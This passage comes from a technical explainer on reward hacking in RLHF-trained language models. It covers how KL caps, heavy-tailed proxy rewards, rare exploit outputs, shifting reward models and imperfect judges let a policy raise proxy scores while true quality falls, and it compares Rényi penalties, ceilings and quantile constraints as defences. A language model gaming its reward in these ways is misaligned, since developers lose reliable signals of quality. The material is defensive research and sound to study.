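The KL term gives less protection when the cap applies to an average over many prompts. Suppose the base model's scores average 0 on every prompt, with a variance of 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the other half. In the ideal solution that Chittepu and colleagues derive in their best-of-n work, all prompts share one multiplier, and each prompt's average moves by that multiplier times its variance. An overall cap of 2 requires a multiplier of 2, so the low-variance prompts average 1 and the high-variance prompts average 3.

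The average true reward is then 0.5. Capping each group at 2 would raise it to 0.75, but would also raise the KL divergence from 2 to 2.67, so minimizing KL divergence selects the worse policy. The best overall cap, 1.6, raises the true reward only to 0.55.

A shared cap also makes sense only if a score of 2 means the same thing on every prompt. Reward models trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't guarantee this, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every comparison unchanged. Subtracting the base model's average score for each prompt would remove any such constant, but this requires sampling several base responses per prompt.

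Averaging the proxy reward over time can also mislead. If the multiplier oscillates and the policy's average proxy reward alternates between 0 in one batch and 4 in the next, a moving average stays at 2. The developer should measure the proxy on fresh responses from the checkpoint that will be deployed.

### Rare extreme scores

Whether the KL term excludes rare extremes depends on how often the base model produces them. If the base model's scores are exactly normal, the probability of a score above 200 is about e⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, and raising it to 1% takes a KL divergence of about 200. But suppose one base response in a million happens to contain an exploit that scores 200. Raising the exploit's share to 1% then requires only

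$$0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{10^{-6}} + 0.99 \log 0.99 \approx 0.08$$

The ordinary tilt needs a KL divergence of 2 to reach the cap, which is more than the exploit needs. A method that minimizes KL divergence at the cap will therefore choose the exploit, and the average true reward will be about −98.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version for *heavy-tailed* scores. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. The construction picks a threshold t and raises the total probability of scores above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average score. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when c = 2.

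| Threshold | Share of outputs above it | Power-law tail, 1/t³ | Exponential tail, e⁻ᵗ | Normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 0.57 | 1.67 | 20 |
| 200 | 1% | 0.10 | 1.94 | 200 |
| 20,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 2.00 | 20,000 |

When the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average proxy reward through rare, extreme outputs, and its KL divergence from the base model shrinks towards zero as those outputs become rarer and more extreme. If the true reward has a light tail, the policy's true reward ends up no higher than the base model's.

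A cap can make this worse. Kwa and colleagues study an objective that gives only limited credit for a high average reward. Once the average is high enough, the objective can improve only by reducing the KL divergence, which pushes the policy back towards the base model except for a few extreme outputs. Minimizing KL divergence while holding the proxy at a cap creates the same incentive.

The reward models tested did not appear to have heavy tails. Starling 7B-alpha, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. An automated search was also run for token sequences with extreme scores. If 1% of responses used the highest-scoring sequence it found, the average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and Starling's scores for random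 tokens were harder to classify as heavy-tailed or light-tailed.

A light-tailed proxy error doesn't by itself make optimization safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, but they think real errors usually violate independence. In their example, true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy adds noise only to responses with quality between −1 and 1. The noise averages zero at every quality level, yet most of the highest proxy rewards go to this middle group. Selecting for ever higher proxy rewards therefore raises average quality only to a limit of 1 (the paper gives the limit as 0).

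### Other ways to limit rare outputs

KL divergence averages the logarithms of probability ratios, so a huge ratio on a rare output adds little to it. *Rényi divergence* gives large ratios more weight. Its order-2 version is the logarithm of the average ratio, which equals the logarithm of one plus the χ² divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues used. In the exploit example, the order-2 divergence is 4.6 for the exploit policy and 4.0 for the ordinary tilt, so minimizing it no longer favors the exploit policy. But if the base model produced the exploit once in 100,000 responses, the exploit policy's divergence would be only 2.4, and minimizing it would favor that policy again.

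*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the increase in the proxy finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. In tests with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks that used particular tokens to inflate the score, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced extreme scores and kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did.

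The blog post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests limiting how much more likely any action can become. If no response could become more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base model, the one-in-a-million exploit would make up at most 0.01% of outputs and add at most 0.02 to the average proxy reward.

A ceiling on each score has a similar effect. With a ceiling of 4, the exploit's score of 200 counts as 4, which is still the highest possible score. Reaching an average of 2 through exploits alone would then require them in half of all responses, at a KL divergence of 6.2. Training instead returns to something close to the ordinary tilt, and the exploit's share falls from 1% to about 0.04%. In this example, the remaining exploits still lower the average true reward by about 4, because each has a true reward of −9,800.

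The 2026 paper *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* tested ceilings on ARGS, which chooses each token by adding a multiple of a reward model's score to the token's log-probability. ARGS steered Qwen3-8B, and GPT-4 compared the steered and unsteered answers to 300 prompts. Without a ceiling, larger multiples raised the average reward, but the share of steered answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the unsteered ones fell below 40%. Ceilings of 2 and 5 per token lowered the average reward and improved GPT-4's verdicts at the larger multiples. With the ceiling of 2, the researchers saw no hacking even at those multiples.

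Ceilings did less well when the aim was to raise the reward model's own score:

| Reward used for steering | Average reward with ARGS | Average reward with controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Original reward | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Reward with a ceiling | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Threshold for each prompt | 3.40 | 3.37 |

Controlled decoding trains a network to predict the final reward from a partial response. The last row uses a smoothed rule that gives nearly full reward to responses well above a threshold and almost none to those well below it. The ideal threshold for a prompt is the average reward the steered model will achieve on it. The researchers estimated this threshold from ten base-model candidates, using whole responses for controlled decoding and possible next tokens for ARGS.

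Setting a threshold for each prompt also avoids pooling unlike prompts under one cap. However, the scores in the table come from the same reward model that steered the answers. GPT-4 is a more independent judge, and in its judgments, answers produced with the threshold rule won or tied 66.8% of all comparisons with unshaped rewards.

Ceilings are a bad choice when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If the reward for each trade has a ceiling and a floor, the agent is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

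### Constraining the whole distribution

A developer can limit every quantile of the scores instead of their average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) does this for harm with a method called RAD, which compares the trained model's distribution of harm scores with a reference model's. RAD is intended to enforce *first-order stochastic dominance*, which means that at every quantile, such as the median or the 99th percentile, the trained model's harm score is no higher than the reference model's.

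RAD relaxes this condition for training. With Q(q) as the cost at quantile q, it requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\bigl(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{trained}}(q),\,0\bigr)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The weights w can emphasize the highest costs, and κ is the required improvement. The formula counts only the quantiles that improve. Suppose every reference response has a cost of 0, and the trained model has a cost of −20 on 99% of responses and 1,000 on the rest. With equal weights the left side is 19.8, which satisfies the κ of 10 used in the experiments, even though the worst outputs have become far worse. Putting all the weight on the worst 5% still gives 16. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the gaps where the trained model is worse vanish. They say these gaps usually approach zero during training, but the constraint doesn't enforce this.

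They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several weightings and compared the results with Safe RLHF, which limits only the average cost:

| Weighting of quantiles | Safe responses, according to the cost model | Wins against Safe RLHF, according to GPT-4o-mini | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, for comparison | 93% | – | – |
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Near one quantile (VaR) | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
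| Only the highest costs (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Rising as a power of q | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Wang distortion, another tail weighting | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |

Emphasizing high costs seems to help, but the evidence is mixed. The cost model guided training, so its evaluations favor models that exploit its errors. GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in training, judged responses to a separate set of adversarial prompts. Most of its win and loss rates varied by several percentage points across the three random seeds, and only the power weighting and a similar exponential weighting had a clear advantage.

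RAD limits harm, but a developer could limit the quantiles of a capped proxy in the same way. For the tilt that averages 2, the 99.5th percentile of the proxy reward is 4.6. It is 6.3 for the even mixture and 200 for the policy with rare extremes, so a limit near 4.6 on this percentile would exclude both failures without new true labels. This approach appears to be untested.

### When a cap goes stale

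A change in the reward model can make an existing cap wrong. If a retrained model gives every response one point more than before, a cap of 2 stops training at an old score of 1, and the true reward falls from 0.75 to 0.5. This is easy to correct by scoring a saved set of responses with both versions and adjusting the cap by the difference.

Converting the cap doesn't work if the new model also ranks responses differently. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* compared how three public reward models ranked ten responses to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM-13B disagreed with Skywork-Llama on 31.0% of pairs and with Skywork-Qwen on 40.3%, where random rankings would disagree on 50%. UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Qwen ranked the same response first for only 19.7% of prompts. The three models had different training data, so successive versions of one reward model would probably agree more. A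 developer who switches to a reward model from another source should still expect to search for the cap again.

A change in the mix of prompts can also move the proxy point. In the example with two groups of prompts, suppose the group with the wide spread grows from half of all requests to 80%. The same trained model then averages 2.6 on the proxy, and its true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.43. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the multiplier in their best-of-n method may be sensitive to this kind of mismatch between calibration and deployment.

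Changes in the policy's abilities can move the proxy point either way. A more capable model may earn high scores with better answers, in which case the old cap stops training too soon. It may instead learn an exploit that earlier models never found, which would make the old cap too high. None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here tracked one cap through successive base models, so it is unknown how quickly caps become outdated.

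The developer should check the true reward again after a change to the base model, training method, prompt format or reward model, or after a large shift in the prompts. Between changes, the developer can watch statistics that need no true labels and compare them with their values when the cap was set. If training finds the one-in-a-million exploit, the multiplier needed to hold the cap falls from 2 to about 0.05, the KL divergence falls from 2 to 0.08, and the 99.5th percentile rises from 4.6 to 200.

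Some failures, such as a new exploit that earns ordinary scores, change none of these statistics, so occasional scheduled checks are also useful. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest pausing training from time to time to ask human evaluators. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* argues more broadly that most metrics work only because people notice when a metric stops tracking the goal and then improve it.

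The check should measure the level of the true reward as well as its covariance with the proxy. In the even mixture, responses scoring above 2 are as bad on average as those scoring below 2, so the covariance is zero, as it is at the real peak. Only the drop in true reward from 0.75 to −0.25 reveals the problem. Testing the base model on the same prompts helps show whether a drop comes from a worse policy or harder prompts.

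### When the true-reward check is also a proxy

Developers often use a stronger model instead of experts to judge responses, so the search for a cap optimizes that model's scores. Suppose the judge has half of the proxy's flaw and gives a response with proxy reward r a score of r − r²/8. For a tilt with average proxy reward m, the judge's average score is m − (m² + 1)/8, which peaks at m = 4, so the search would set the cap there. The judge's average score would have risen from −0.13 to 1.88, while the average true reward would have returned to its starting value of −0.25.

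An error in the judge's scores moves their peak only if the error changes with the proxy reward. At that peak, the judge's scores have zero covariance with the proxy. If the error has a positive covariance with the proxy there, the true reward has a negative covariance of the same size, which means the cap is too high. A developer can test for this by having experts label some responses near the cap, subtracting their labels from the judge's scores, and checking whether the difference grows with the proxy reward.

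Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that training on the average of many reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward, provided their errors are unbiased. When the models share errors, hacking persists. For example, if each judge's error has a variance of 1 and any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four judges reduces the variance only to 0.63, and no number of judges can bring it below 0.5.

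Disagreement between judges sets a lower limit on their errors. If two judges disagree on 40% of pairs and each pair has one right answer, at least one judge must be wrong on 20% or more. Judges that agree can still both be wrong, since they may have learned the same mistake.

The more policies a developer compares using an imperfect check, the more the highest score is likely to overstate the quality of the policy that earned it. This winner's curse applies to a judge's systematic errors as well as to noisy labels. Scoring new responses with the same judge doesn't remove the bias, because it comes from the judge rather than the sample. Expert labels that weren't used to choose the policy do remove it, but once the developer uses them to choose the next cap, they are no longer an independent check on that cap.
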